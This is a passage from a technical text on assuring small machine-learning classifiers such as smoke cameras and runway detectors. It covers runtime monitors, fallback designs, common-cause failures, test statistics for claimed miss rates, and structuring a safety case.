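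An input check can come closer to detecting errors if it takes the network's answer into account. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called SafeML to a small convolutional traffic-sign classifier. SafeML compares the colours of each picture with those of the training pictures for the predicted sign. If the network labels a dark, partly hidden sign "60 km/h", the picture's colours have to resemble those of the training pictures for that sign. The paper reports only a handful of cases, too few to show how often the method works. In one set of ten, it rejected eight answers, two of which were correct. The paper also reports occasional missed errors.

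Another approach is to train the monitor on examples of the network's failures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor that predicts whether the object detector YOLOv8l has missed a person. They labelled a picture "unsafe" if the detector had missed anyone in it and "safe" otherwise.

The monitor compares the detector's internal features with a description of the same picture from DINO, a large general-purpose vision network. Two small networks, called encoders, turn these into two lists of 64 numbers. Training makes the lists point in similar directions for safe pictures and in different directions for unsafe ones. The monitor rejects a picture if the angle between them is too large. Two random lists of this length are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the researchers expect the monitor to reject unfamiliar pictures by default.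 That is not certain, because the encoders' outputs for unfamiliar pictures are not random and could drift toward fixed values that point in similar directions.

Zimmermann and colleagues set the monitor's threshold to reject 5% of safe pictures. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of all people in ordinary photographs. In the photographs that the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people. With three methods that detect unfamiliar images, the figure was only 65.1% to 65.5%, almost the same as with no monitor. This supports Guérin and colleagues' argument, although the comparison favours the new monitor because it learned from labelled failures and the other three did not. With a simpler monitor trained on the same labels but using only DINO's description, the figure was 69.1%.

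The benefit was much smaller in pictures with rain, snow or fog, where the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the detector still missed 28.6% of the people in accepted pictures. Averaged over six kinds of unfamiliar picture, including cartoons and sketches, the share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion that the monitor achieves 85% on both ordinary and unfamiliar pictures is therefore wrong for the unfamiliar ones.

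These figures leave out the people in rejected pictures, which probably include many crowded scenes. If a detector misses each person independently with a probability of 35.7%, it misses at least one person in a group of ten 99% of the time. A monitor could therefore improve its score partly by learning to reject crowds, and none of the comparisons rules this out. All the test pictures also appear to contain people, whereas most pictures from a hazard camera show no hazard. The rate of false rejections on empty scenes is unknown.

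The researchers also chose the threshold using the detector's training images. Detectors usually perform better on images they were trained on than on new ones, so the actual rate may differ from the intended 5% in use.

### Memory and delay

DINO has 86 million parameters. Even at one byte each, they would need about 86 times the flash memory of a typical microcontroller. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay but expect it to be significant, and they suggest checking only some of the frames in a video. This may be practical on a vehicle's computer.

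The runway monitors need far less memory. The input monitor stores only an upper and lower limit for each of its four statistics. Computing entropy for a 96-by-96-pixel picture requires a table of 256 counts, or 512 bytes. For a network with 256 features, each box in the model monitor would also need 512 bytes if every limit took one byte. Dario and colleagues did not measure memory or delay, so these are estimates. Running the operating-conditions and input monitors first also saves energy, because the device can skip the network when either rejects a picture.

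Lamaakal and colleagues compared several model monitors on microcontrollers, including their own method, SNAP-UQ, which predicts one layer's output from the previous layer's. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 classifiers on the larger of two chips.

| Method | Flash (KB) | Peak RAM (KB) | Time (ms) | Energy (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network with a confidence score | 280 | 128 | 95 | 3.7 |
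| Early-exit ensemble | 540 | 190 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Separate networks | 680 | 176 | 125 | 4.6 |
| SNAP-UQ | 292 | 120 | 83 | 3.3 |

Neither ensemble fitted on the smaller chip. Lamaakal and colleagues compiled SNAP-UQ and the plain network differently, so the table does not show how much delay the monitor adds. SNAP-UQ appears to run faster than the plain network even though it does extra work, which they estimate at less than 2% more multiplications.

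On a stream of corrupted handwritten digits, SNAP-UQ took a median of 24 frames to detect a lasting fall in accuracy, compared with 42 for the plain network's confidence score. A 24-frame delay is less than a second at 30 frames a second, but 24 minutes at one frame a minute.

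## What the system does after a rejection

A fire hidden by fog still needs a response after a monitor rejects the image. Hodge and colleagues therefore expect a network's deployment plan to state the response to each monitor alert, including what the system does immediately and how engineers later correct the cause. They add that safety guarantees may not hold once a system leaves its operational design domain (ODD). The response has to work in those conditions, so testing it only in clear air is not enough.

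### Safe states in three uses

A smoke camera in fog can report "cannot see" as a fault, much as fire-alarm panels use separate signals for a fire and a broken detector. The report prompts a duty officer to send a ranger or point another camera at the slope, and the risk stays high until someone does. The control room also has to treat silence as a fault, because a camera with a dead battery can't report anything. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) describe railway components that exchange messages in regular cycles, where a component that stays silent for many cycles counts as broken.

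A ground robot can usually reach a safe state by stopping. A slow delivery robot that stops on a pavement gets in people's way but seldom hurts them. Stopping is dangerous where something else cannot stop in time, as on a level crossing, in a fast traffic lane or in front of a forklift in fog. A car that brakes sharply whenever its classifier rejects an image risks being hit from behind. To stop safely, it needs somewhere to pull over and enough working perception to get there.

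An aircraft cannot stop in the air, but if its runway detector becomes unreliable during the approach, the crew can abandon the landing, climb away and try again. This uses fuel, and fog may still cover the runway at the next attempt, so the aircraft must carry enough fuel to reach another airport. A single rejected picture cannot be enough reason to abandon a landing, because the three runway monitors in the previous section together rejected 40.8% of pictures. If those rejections were independent, the monitors would reject at least one of ten successive pictures on 99.5% of approaches. A workable rule must require several rejections in a row, although there is little time to wait for them close to the ground.

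### Omitting an answer instead of guessing

Khokhar and colleagues argue that designers should give up on perfect accuracy and build classifiers that omit doubtful answers. Any classifier will make errors on inputs that nobody expected, and the rest of the system can detect a missing answer but usually not a wrong one. If a car's sign reader gives no answer, the car can use satellite positioning, alert the driver or brake. The argument holds only if the system has such a fallback and does not need it too often. They accept both conditions, noting that stopping is not an option in aerospace and that a classifier that omits too many correct answers becomes almost unusable.

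Their measurements show how many correct answers rejection can discard. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues tested AlexNet on photographs of ten kinds of object, 30% of them altered by noise, colour changes or rotation. They combined a check on the input with a threshold on the network's confidence. Wrong answers fell by two thirds, from 40.8% of all pictures to 13.9%, but correct answers also fell, from 59.2% to 33.7%. The system rejected 52% of the pictures, and the network had been right about almost half of those. Of the answers it still gave, 29% were wrong, compared with 41% before, so they were still not trustworthy. A confidence threshold alone roughly halved the errors and kept more of the correct answers, which made up 50.8% of all pictures.

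The method worked much better on sensor readings from a metro system, where Khokhar and colleagues used it to cut the error rate of a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) from 12.6% to almost zero. Nearly every answer they rejected was wrong. The unfamiliar readings were evidently easy to tell apart from familiar ones. None of their image tests came close, and those tests used full-sized networks and no foggy pictures.

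### Five designs for a fallback

The simplest design raises an alarm for every rejection. It needs only the monitor's decision, and it suits a machine that can stop with little disruption. On the foggy hillside in the previous section, the input monitor would reject about 19% of pictures, so a camera taking one picture a minute would raise an average of 274 alarms a day.

Handing over means giving a person the picture, or control of the vehicle, and letting them decide. That person also sees little in thick fog and needs time to understand the situation. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes five seconds to respond travels almost 140 m. A warning when visibility starts to fall would give the driver more time. Reis, Serôdio and Branco (2026), in *Edge-VisionGuard*, built a compact network that detects fog, glare, darkness and low light instead of objects. It classified visibility correctly in every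 test, but the scenes were synthetic. The sensors they list are a camera facing the driver, a motion sensor and a light sensor. None of these captures images of the road, so the result is weak evidence that the network would detect real fog ahead.

In a third design, a complex controller that uses the classifier runs the machine while a much simpler one stands ready to take over. Engineers can prove what the simple controller will do because it follows a few explicit rules. For a robot moving at speed $v$, with a response delay $\tau$ and braking deceleration $a$, it might brake as soon as the distance $d$ to the nearest object satisfies

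$$d \leq v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the limit is 1.2 m. The proof holds only if the measured distance is accurate and the brakes work as assumed. If the same camera supplies the distance and the classifier's images, fog can cause both controllers to fail. On a wet floor, the actual deceleration may be lower than assumed.

A second sensor of a different kind avoids some of this dependence. Radar can detect a vehicle through fog that hides it from a camera. How much the second sensor helps depends on the rule that combines the two. Suppose a camera misses 10% of hazards, another sensor misses 20%, and their misses are independent. A system that raises an alarm when either sensor detects a hazard misses 2% of hazards, while one that requires both to agree misses 28% but raises far fewer false alarms.

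*ForestProtector*, the forest-fire system, combines its sensors using something closer to the stricter rule. Three small stations measure smoke, temperature and humidity, and their readings determine where the camera points. The system sends an alert only if its vision software then detects the fire. This requirement should reduce false alarms, but it also means the smoke sensors cannot back up the camera in fog. The smoke sensors also responded strongly only to nearby gases, and the stations stop collecting data when it rains.

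*ForestProtector* also uses the fifth design, switching to another algorithm when the light changes. It uses a neural network to find smoke by day and simpler rules to find flames by night. The network found 93% of the smoke videos in its test set, though in one of the published examples it misclassified fog as smoke. The researchers chose the thresholds for the night rules using 50 night videos with fire and 50 without, but did not report how accurate those rules were.

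They also don't say what triggers the switch. Dusk is the weak point because smoke is already hard to see and flames may not yet stand out. If the device switches at a single light level, passing clouds could make it change back and forth. Running both algorithms during twilight and accepting an alarm from either would avoid this, but it would require more computing and produce more false alarms. A light sensor also can't detect every condition that matters. Fog at noon is bright, so the device would keep using the daytime network. Because the night rules are based on flames, they can miss a fire that only smoulders or burns behind a ridge.

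### Failures with a common cause

Taking more pictures does not remove the need for a fallback if the same condition can hide the hazard in every frame. Suppose a camera misses a fire in 10% of frames, and the software raises an alarm if any of five frames shows smoke. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the fire in all five is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. But if fog hides the smoke in every frame for 5% of fires, the system misses at least 5% of fires, which is 5,000 times the calculated rate. Taking 20 frames instead of five would not help detect those fires. Extra frames also add false alarms. If each frame has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, 4.9% of harmless groups of five frames trigger an alarm.

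As with alarm thresholds, the miss rate per frame cannot reveal the problem, so testers have to count missed fires as well.

Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several components that should back each other up, such as two cameras on the same tower. If each camera takes one picture of a fire and misses it 10% of the time, both would miss 1% of fires if their errors were independent. If fog hides 5% of fires from both and their other misses are independent, both miss about 5.3%, so the second camera removes less than half of the misses. A camera across the valley helps more if the same fog doesn't cover both sites. A shared power supply or software fault can also disable both cameras at once.

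Networks with different designs can fail on the same pictures too, even without fog. Khokhar and colleagues measured this on pictures of flowers, faces and food, some of them altered. Even with a confidence threshold, DenseNet121 gave wrong answers on 5.1% of pictures and InceptionV3 on 6.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.3% of pictures, but both were wrong on about 4%. When DenseNet121 was wrong, InceptionV3 was also wrong in roughly four cases out of five. The 4% includes pictures that the two networks labelled differently, so comparing their answers would still catch some of these shared errors. It would catch none in an alarm with only two classes, where two wrong answers are always the same.

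The classifiers often rejected the same pictures. DenseNet121 rejected 32.7% of the pictures, and InceptionV3 also rejected about 70% of those. This overlap limits the value of a recovery block, a design in which each classifier passes the pictures it rejects to the next. A later classifier may also answer when it should not. DenseNet121 with a threshold rejected 26% of altered food pictures, while a recovery block of five classifiers rejected only 12%. The published figures don't show how many of the additional answers were correct.

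### The time budget

A fallback also has to act soon enough. The total delay must satisfy

$$t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{process}} + t_{\text{confirm}} + t_{\text{act}} \leq t_{\text{available}}$$

where the terms on the left are the wait for the next picture, the processing time, any further pictures needed for confirmation, and the time to reach the safe state. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that the useful response time depends on the physical process, and that a robot's target may be out of date before it acts. In a field test of *ForestProtector*, alerts took about two minutes, and most of that was the smoke network's processing time. Such a delay may be tolerable if a fire crew needs half an hour to arrive, but a moving robot has a second or two.

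Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) tested such a robot in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*. Their Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot for teaching and research, drove along a lane toward an obstacle 70 cm away. Its onboard Raspberry Pi 3B+ ran a novelty detector, which compressed each picture into 30 numbers and measured how unusual those numbers were. Pictures of a clear lane counted as familiar. If a picture's score exceeded a threshold, the software set the wheel speeds to zero.

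The researchers made 40 runs, ten with each of four obstacles. The robot stopped in time in 35 of them (87.5%) and hit the obstacle in the other five. In 20 of the successful runs, it stopped less than 20 cm from the obstacle. The detector recognised the obstacle in all 40 runs, but in the five collisions its result came only after the impact.

The camera took 30 pictures a second, while the detector typically needed about 0.54 seconds to process one. The detector always processed the newest picture and skipped those in between. An obstacle that appeared just after the detector had taken a picture therefore could not be detected until the detector had finished that check and the next one. The longest delay is the sum of two successive processing times, which the table gives for the five collisions.

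| Collision | Second-to-last check (s) | Last check (s) | Sum (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 1.82 |

Yuhas and colleagues suspect that some checks were slow because the operating system did not guarantee the detector processor time when it needed it. A common remedy is a watchdog timer, which reacts when a task takes too long. All ten checks in the table took more than 0.6 seconds, so a timer set to that limit would have started braking before the detector finished. It would also have caused many needless stops, because a typical check takes 0.54 seconds, only slightly less than the limit.

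The robot probably already stops too readily. The researchers set the threshold so that a fifth of familiar pictures would exceed it. If the robot saw similar pictures on an empty lane and checked about two a second, it would brake roughly every three seconds. Every run had an obstacle, so the success rate doesn't measure needless stops. The lane-following software used no neural network, so the experiment tested how quickly a detector can trigger braking, not whether it catches a classifier's mistakes. *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (2024) continued this work on a Duckiebot with a faster computer, treating bright light as the unfamiliar condition.

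Designers should plan for the longest delay. A larger robot moving at 2 m/s needs 3.2 m to stop with the typical delay of 1.08 seconds and 6.1 m with the longest delay of 2.53 seconds, according to the braking formula above. If fog limits its view to 5 m, it can stop in time only with the typical delay. Slowing to just under 1.7 m/s would let it stop within 5 m in both cases, so a robot that can measure visibility may be able to continue at reduced speed instead of stopping.

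### Operators who stop trusting alarms

When the response depends on a person, frequent false alarms can make it fail. At the earlier rate of about 33 false alarms a day per camera, a site with one fire a month would have about 1,000 false alarms for each real fire. An operator who has checked hundreds of false alarms caused by clouds has good reason to look less carefully or mute the camera.

Suppose the device misses 5% of fires, each detected fire sets off one alarm, and the operator checks only half of all alarms. The system misses 52.5% of fires, although the device meets its 5% target. A fire that sets off alarms for an hour gives the operator more chances to notice it, but not if someone has muted the camera's alarms, for example because of false alarms in fog. A supervisor can measure the effect of unchecked alarms by occasionally feeding recorded fires into the system and counting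 how many get a response.

Reporting poor visibility separately from smoke reduces the load on operators. In the earlier example, it would replace the 480 alarms from eight hours of fog with one fault message when the fog arrives and another when it clears. If fog is common, operators may come to ignore fault messages too. A hillside that is foggy 20% of the time is hidden from its camera for the equivalent of 73 days a year, and someone or something else has to watch it during that time.

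## How much testing supports a claimed failure rate

A device that catches the hazard in all 300 test images may still miss almost 1% of hazards in service. Choosing the alarm threshold by the conformal method keeps the expected miss rate within a target. Engineers then have to test the finished device on different hazard images without changing the threshold, and the number of those images limits how low a miss rate they can claim.

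### Tests with few misses or none

If the true miss rate is $p$ and the images are independent, the device catches all $n$ hazards with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A device that misses more than about 1% of hazards would have less than a 5% chance of getting through a test of 300 hazard images without a miss. With 3,000 hazard images, the same is true of a device that misses more than about 0.1%. Harmless images don't count towards these totals, so a month of pictures from a hillside without fires is no evidence of how often the device misses fires.

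Each observed miss raises the bound, as the table shows.

| Misses in the test | Upper bound with 300 images (%) | Images needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 628 |

Engineers have to choose the number of test images before they start. Suppose they plan to use 299 images and allow no misses, but after seeing one miss they extend the test to 473 images and allow that one. A device with a true miss rate of 1% then has two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

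If developers retrain the network after a miss, they can no longer count earlier test results toward the claimed failure rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as support for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software that the claim covers. Changing the alarm threshold also means starting the tests over, because it changes which hazards the device misses.

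### Video frames and reused images

Successive video frames are not independent, because haze that hides a plume in one frame probably hides it in the next. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect $D$. With $m$ frames per clip and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results within a clip,

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{D}$$

Suppose a test uses 3,000 frames from 100 clips, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same clip. The design effect is $1 + 29 \times 0.5 = 15.5$, so the frames are equivalent to about 194 independent images. If the device misses none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1.5%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent images. Increasing the number of frames per clip to 300 would raise the effective sample size only to 199, whereas adding another 100 clips of the original length would double it from 194.

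If a test has no misses, engineers can't use it to estimate how strongly results from frames in the same clip are correlated, because every frame has the same result. They can avoid needing this estimate by counting clips instead of frames. If the device misses nothing in 100 independent clips, they can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of such clips contain a miss. If the clips are equally long, the same limit applies to the share of missed frames.

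Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe dependence between tests with two unknowns: the probability of a failure and the probability that another failure immediately follows. Suppose a camera misses 1% of hazard frames and half of its misses are immediately followed by another, so its misses come in runs with longer gaps between them. In a simple model of this kind, the camera has a 22% chance of processing 300 consecutive hazard frames without a miss, compared with 5% if the frames were independent.

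Two almost identical test images provide little more evidence than one. A test image that nearly duplicates a training image provides even less, because the network was trained on almost the same image. If 100 of 300 test images nearly duplicate training images, only the other 200 count, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. Splitting the data by fire or by site, instead of by frame, keeps most near-duplicates of training images out of the test set.

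Tuning on the test images also weakens the bound. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of a network, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and keep one that misses none of 300 images. If the versions failed independently, the chance that at least one would pass this test is 63%. Versions tested on the same images tend to share their misses, which lowers this chance, but it can still be well above the 5% chance for a single version. The final test needs images that were not used to choose the network, its compression or its threshold.

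### Weighting each condition by its frequency

A test can also mislead if its mix of conditions differs from the mix in service. An operational profile gives the probability of each condition in use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, distinguish it from the operational design domain (ODD), which lists the permitted conditions without their frequencies. The overall miss rate is

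$$M = \sum_c f_c\, m_c$$

where $f_c$ is the share of hazards that occur in condition $c$ and $m_c$ is the miss rate in that condition.

| Condition | Share of hazards (%) | Miss rate (%) | Misses per 1,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| Night | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Fog | 2 | 40 | 8 |

The total is 25 misses per 1,000 hazards, or 2.5%. About a third of those misses occur in fog, although only 2% of hazards do. A random sample of 300 hazards would include about six in fog, and even if the device caught all six, its miss rate in fog could be as high as 39%. Testers therefore have to collect extra foggy images, then weight the fog miss rate by fog's 2% share of hazards when they calculate the total.

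The weights must be shares of hazards, which can differ from shares of time. Suppose a site has clear weather 90% of the time, night 8% and fog 2%, but intruders are four times as likely to arrive in an hour of darkness or fog as in a clear hour. About 31% of intrusions then happen in darkness or fog, and the overall miss rate is 5.6%. For forest fires, the correction may go the other way, since fog dampens vegetation.

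Test datasets seldom have the same mix of inputs as the site where the classifier is used. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats a public dataset as only a proxy until someone has established how it relates to the intended use. The paper cites a language model that scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, so the model's overall reliability depends heavily on how often users give it each kind of task.

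Testers who divide operating conditions more finely still need to know how common each condition is before they can calculate an overall failure rate. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) divides camera faults such as scratches, dirt and misalignment into five groups, with 252 combinations in all. To show a miss rate below 1% in each combination, testers would need about 75,000 hazard images in total.

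### Estimating errors region by region

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply the same kind of sum to thousands of small regions, called cells, in the space of possible inputs:

$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here $Op_i$ is the probability that an input in service falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies. The researchers make each cell smaller than the distance between the closest inputs with different labels, so that one correct label should apply throughout the cell. They estimate $Op_i$ from how densely the existing data fill that part of the space. To estimate $\lambda_i$, they sample slightly altered inputs within the cell and count how many the network misclassifies.

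In their first example, a model classifies points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. They estimate an error rate of 0.49%, compared with 1.8% on ordinary test points. They also give 0.49% as the upper bound, but applying their own formula to the variance they report would put it at about 0.88%.

Images have too many dimensions for a complete grid. For handwritten digits (MNIST) and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the researchers compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers and checked only the cells with the highest estimated probability. The estimated error rates were 3.7% for MNIST and 23.4% for CIFAR-10, compared with 2.4% and 8.5% on ordinary test images. They calculated no confidence bound for either estimate, so neither can support a claim that the error rate is below a stated limit. Checking the 23,000 cells for CIFAR-10 at 6.7 seconds each would take about 43 hours on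 one machine.

The method assumes that the network's most common answer in a cell is correct if the cell contains no labelled image. This is a particular problem for hazard alarms, because if the network answers "no hazard" throughout a region of thick fog, the method counts its misses as correct answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong where a network performs worse than chance, and suggest paying people to label such regions.

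### Very low failure rates

A device would have to catch 30 million independent hazards without a miss to show a miss rate of one in 10 million. Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument for life-critical software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If software may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

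Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the required testing enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs. They estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. For cars, *SceML* (2021) cites an estimate that it would take almost 8 billion kilometres of driving to show, with 95% confidence, a lower failure rate than human drivers have.

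A smoke camera is easier to test because its operators may accept a miss rate near 1% and it takes few pictures. If it takes one picture a minute, a computer that processes 50 a second could get through a year of them in about three hours. Butler and Finelli accept that such slow systems allow faster testing, but someone still has to judge whether each answer is right, and the main shortage is of labelled hazards.

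Knowledge from before the test can reduce the number needed. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference for this. The assessor states only a limited belief, and the method takes the least favourable assumptions that are consistent with it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, derive bounds of this kind for classifiers. If the assessor's prior confidence that the miss rate is at most $\epsilon$ is $a$, then after $n$ hazards without a miss, confidence that it is at most $b$ is at least

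$$\frac{a(1-\epsilon)^n}{a(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}$$

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.1% needs only 83 hazards to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%. One who starts out 50% confident needs 326, more than the 299 of the simple test. The reduction in testing therefore comes from the assessor's initial confidence, which the assessor must support with separate evidence.

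Testing components separately can also reduce the amount of test data needed. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If they fail independently, the estimated probability that the car fails to brake is 0.0011%. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure. But if fog makes two sensors miss the same pedestrian in 0.1% of encounters, the failure rate is at least 0.1%, about 90 times the estimate. Butler and Finelli had already warned that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates for which the argument assumes it.

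### Simulated fog as evidence

Simulation can produce any number of images of hazards in fog, but they are useful evidence only to the extent that they predict misses in real fog. Suppose a device misses 0.1% of 100,000 simulated hazards and none of 59 real ones. The real images alone cannot rule out a miss rate of 5%, so claiming a rate of 0.1% in real fog means trusting the simulator beyond what anyone has checked.

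Tests in simulated fog can support a claimed failure rate only if the device misses simulated and real hazards at similar rates at the same visibility and distance. Fog that looks convincing to a person may not meet this condition, because the simulator has to reproduce what causes misses, including the loss of contrast with distance, sensor noise and the camera's automatic exposure. The fog in ImageNet-C doesn't vary with distance, and the fog in the drone study weakens noise along with contrast, so neither would qualify without a comparison against real fog. A dimmed photograph has the same weakness as a substitute for night. The mix of fog densities must also match the site, and engineers need to check that a network trained on simulated fog hasn't simply adapted to the simulator.

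In their paper on scenario testing, Zhao and colleagues report that the field still lacks rigorous methods for turning a simulator's fidelity into a measurable risk, and they offer a measure as a first step. For now, simulated fog is better suited to finding weaknesses and deciding which real pictures to collect than to proving a low miss rate.

Finding many weaknesses may not reduce risk much if they rarely cause failures. Zhao and colleagues compare software faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years with faults that each cause one every five years. Removing one of the frequent faults prevents as many failures as removing a thousand of the rare ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that testing without regard to the operational profile can waste effort on inputs that rarely occur in use.

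### Records from service

Monitoring in use can measure how often fog and darkness occur at the site, and operators can count false alarms because they check every alarm. Evidence about misses builds up slowly. If a camera sees one fire a month and catches all of them for a year, the upper bound on its miss rate is still 22%. If 38 such cameras each see different fires, they record 300 fires in about eight months, provided the software doesn't change in that time.

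The records also tend to leave out misses. Suppose 100 fires occur in view of a camera, it misses 10, and people report only three of those. The records then show 90 detections and three misses, a miss rate of 3.2% instead of 10%. Fire-service reports or a second camera can reveal more of the misses, though fog may hide the same fires from witnesses and the second camera.

Operators can find missed hazards later only if the device keeps its pictures. Salako and Muhammad describe a large American trial of connected-vehicle warnings in which researchers recorded video and vehicle data continuously, so they could identify missed alerts as well as false ones. A smoke camera that stores one 96-by-96-pixel colour picture a minute produces about 14.5 GB a year, which fits on a small memory card. Checking the pictures takes more work than storing them. If one in 10,000 pictures without an alarm shows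 a missed hazard, a person has to look at about 30,000 of them, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The log should also record whether each error was a miss or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad show that leaving this out can make a classifier look better than it should. After one failure of unknown type, a long enough run without failures can restore a cautious assessor's confidence. If the type is known, the same assessor may have no confidence left, however long the classifier then runs without failing, because a good classifier might almost never make that type of error. This extreme result does not arise if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error.

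Monitoring without labels can give an earlier warning, but it doesn't measure the miss rate. With a 5% false-warning rate and one batch of images a day, Nguyen and colleagues' monitor would give about 18 false warnings a year. It compares versions of the network that differ only in the last layer, so if fog removes the evidence of a fire in earlier layers, all the versions may output "no hazard" and the monitor may give no warning.

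## Safety cases, standards and law

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A low miss rate in tests is not enough to show that a smoke camera is safe to rely on, because the rate may hold only in clear weather or the operators may have muted the alarm. The safety case considers such facts together.

The argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until a test result, an inspection or a design document can support each one. It also includes any assumptions and the context in which the claims hold, such as the operational design domain (ODD). Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses rectangles for claims and circles for evidence.

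### A short case for a smoke camera

Suppose a camera watches a slope up to 1 km away. Its ODD is daylight with at least 2 km of visibility, which excludes dense fog. The main claim is that the whole system, including the people who respond, misses at most 5% of the fires that start on the slope by day. The argument divides this claim into four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Within the ODD, the camera misses at most 5% of fires | No misses in recordings of 59 independent fires, with the finished device and a fixed threshold |
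| The system notices when dense fog covers the slope (**the step most likely to fail**) | Visibility sensor readings compared with what observers could see |
| After a fog warning, a ranger watches the slope from closer by | Records of drills on foggy days |
| Operators respond to every fire alarm | Their responses to recorded fires fed into the system |

With no misses in 59 fires, engineers can be 95% confident in the first sub-claim, but only for conditions like those in the recordings. The recordings have to include thin fog, because it greatly reduces a plume's contrast. If visibility means the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, a plume 1 km away keeps only 22% at the edge of this ODD.

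Noticing the fog is the step most likely to fail, because a visibility sensor measures the air around the tower, which can be in sunshine while fog fills the valley. Suppose 10% of daytime fires start while dense fog covers the slope, and the sensor fails to detect the fog in 30% of those cases. Then for 3% of daytime fires, the camera can't detect the fire and nobody sends a ranger. If the camera also misses 5% of the fires that start without dense fog, the system misses $0.9 \times 5\% + 3\% = 7.5\%$ of daytime fires, even if the ranger and operators make no mistakes.

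The main claim is then false, although the camera passed its test. To keep the total at 5%, the sensor could miss the fog in at most one in 20 cases. Checking whether a landmark on the slope is still visible would be better evidence, because it tests visibility through the same air that the smoke classifier depends on.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. The method has six stages, each with its own documents and its own part of the argument.

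In the first stage, engineers set out what the system needs from the component, before anyone chooses a network or a metric. They take account of other sensors and of people who could catch an error. A ranger who can see the slope lowers the performance required of the camera, but by less than it seems if the ranger has come to trust the camera.

The second stage turns this need into measurable requirements for performance and robustness. The guidance gives the examples of detecting any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and doing so across a defined range of lighting. A smoke camera needs a maximum miss rate instead of a minimum accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues warn that some errors do more harm than others, such as reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph rather than as 30 mph. Experts or simulations then check whether meeting these requirements would make the system safe.

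The third stage covers data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the smoke camera, relevant pictures are taken from a similar height with a similar lens, and a complete set includes haze, low sun and thin fog. The engineers divide the data into three sets: one for training, one for the developers' own tests, and one for verification, which the developers never see.

In the fourth stage, the developers train the network and record why they chose its type and settings. For a compact classifier, this record should also explain the level of quantization or pruning.

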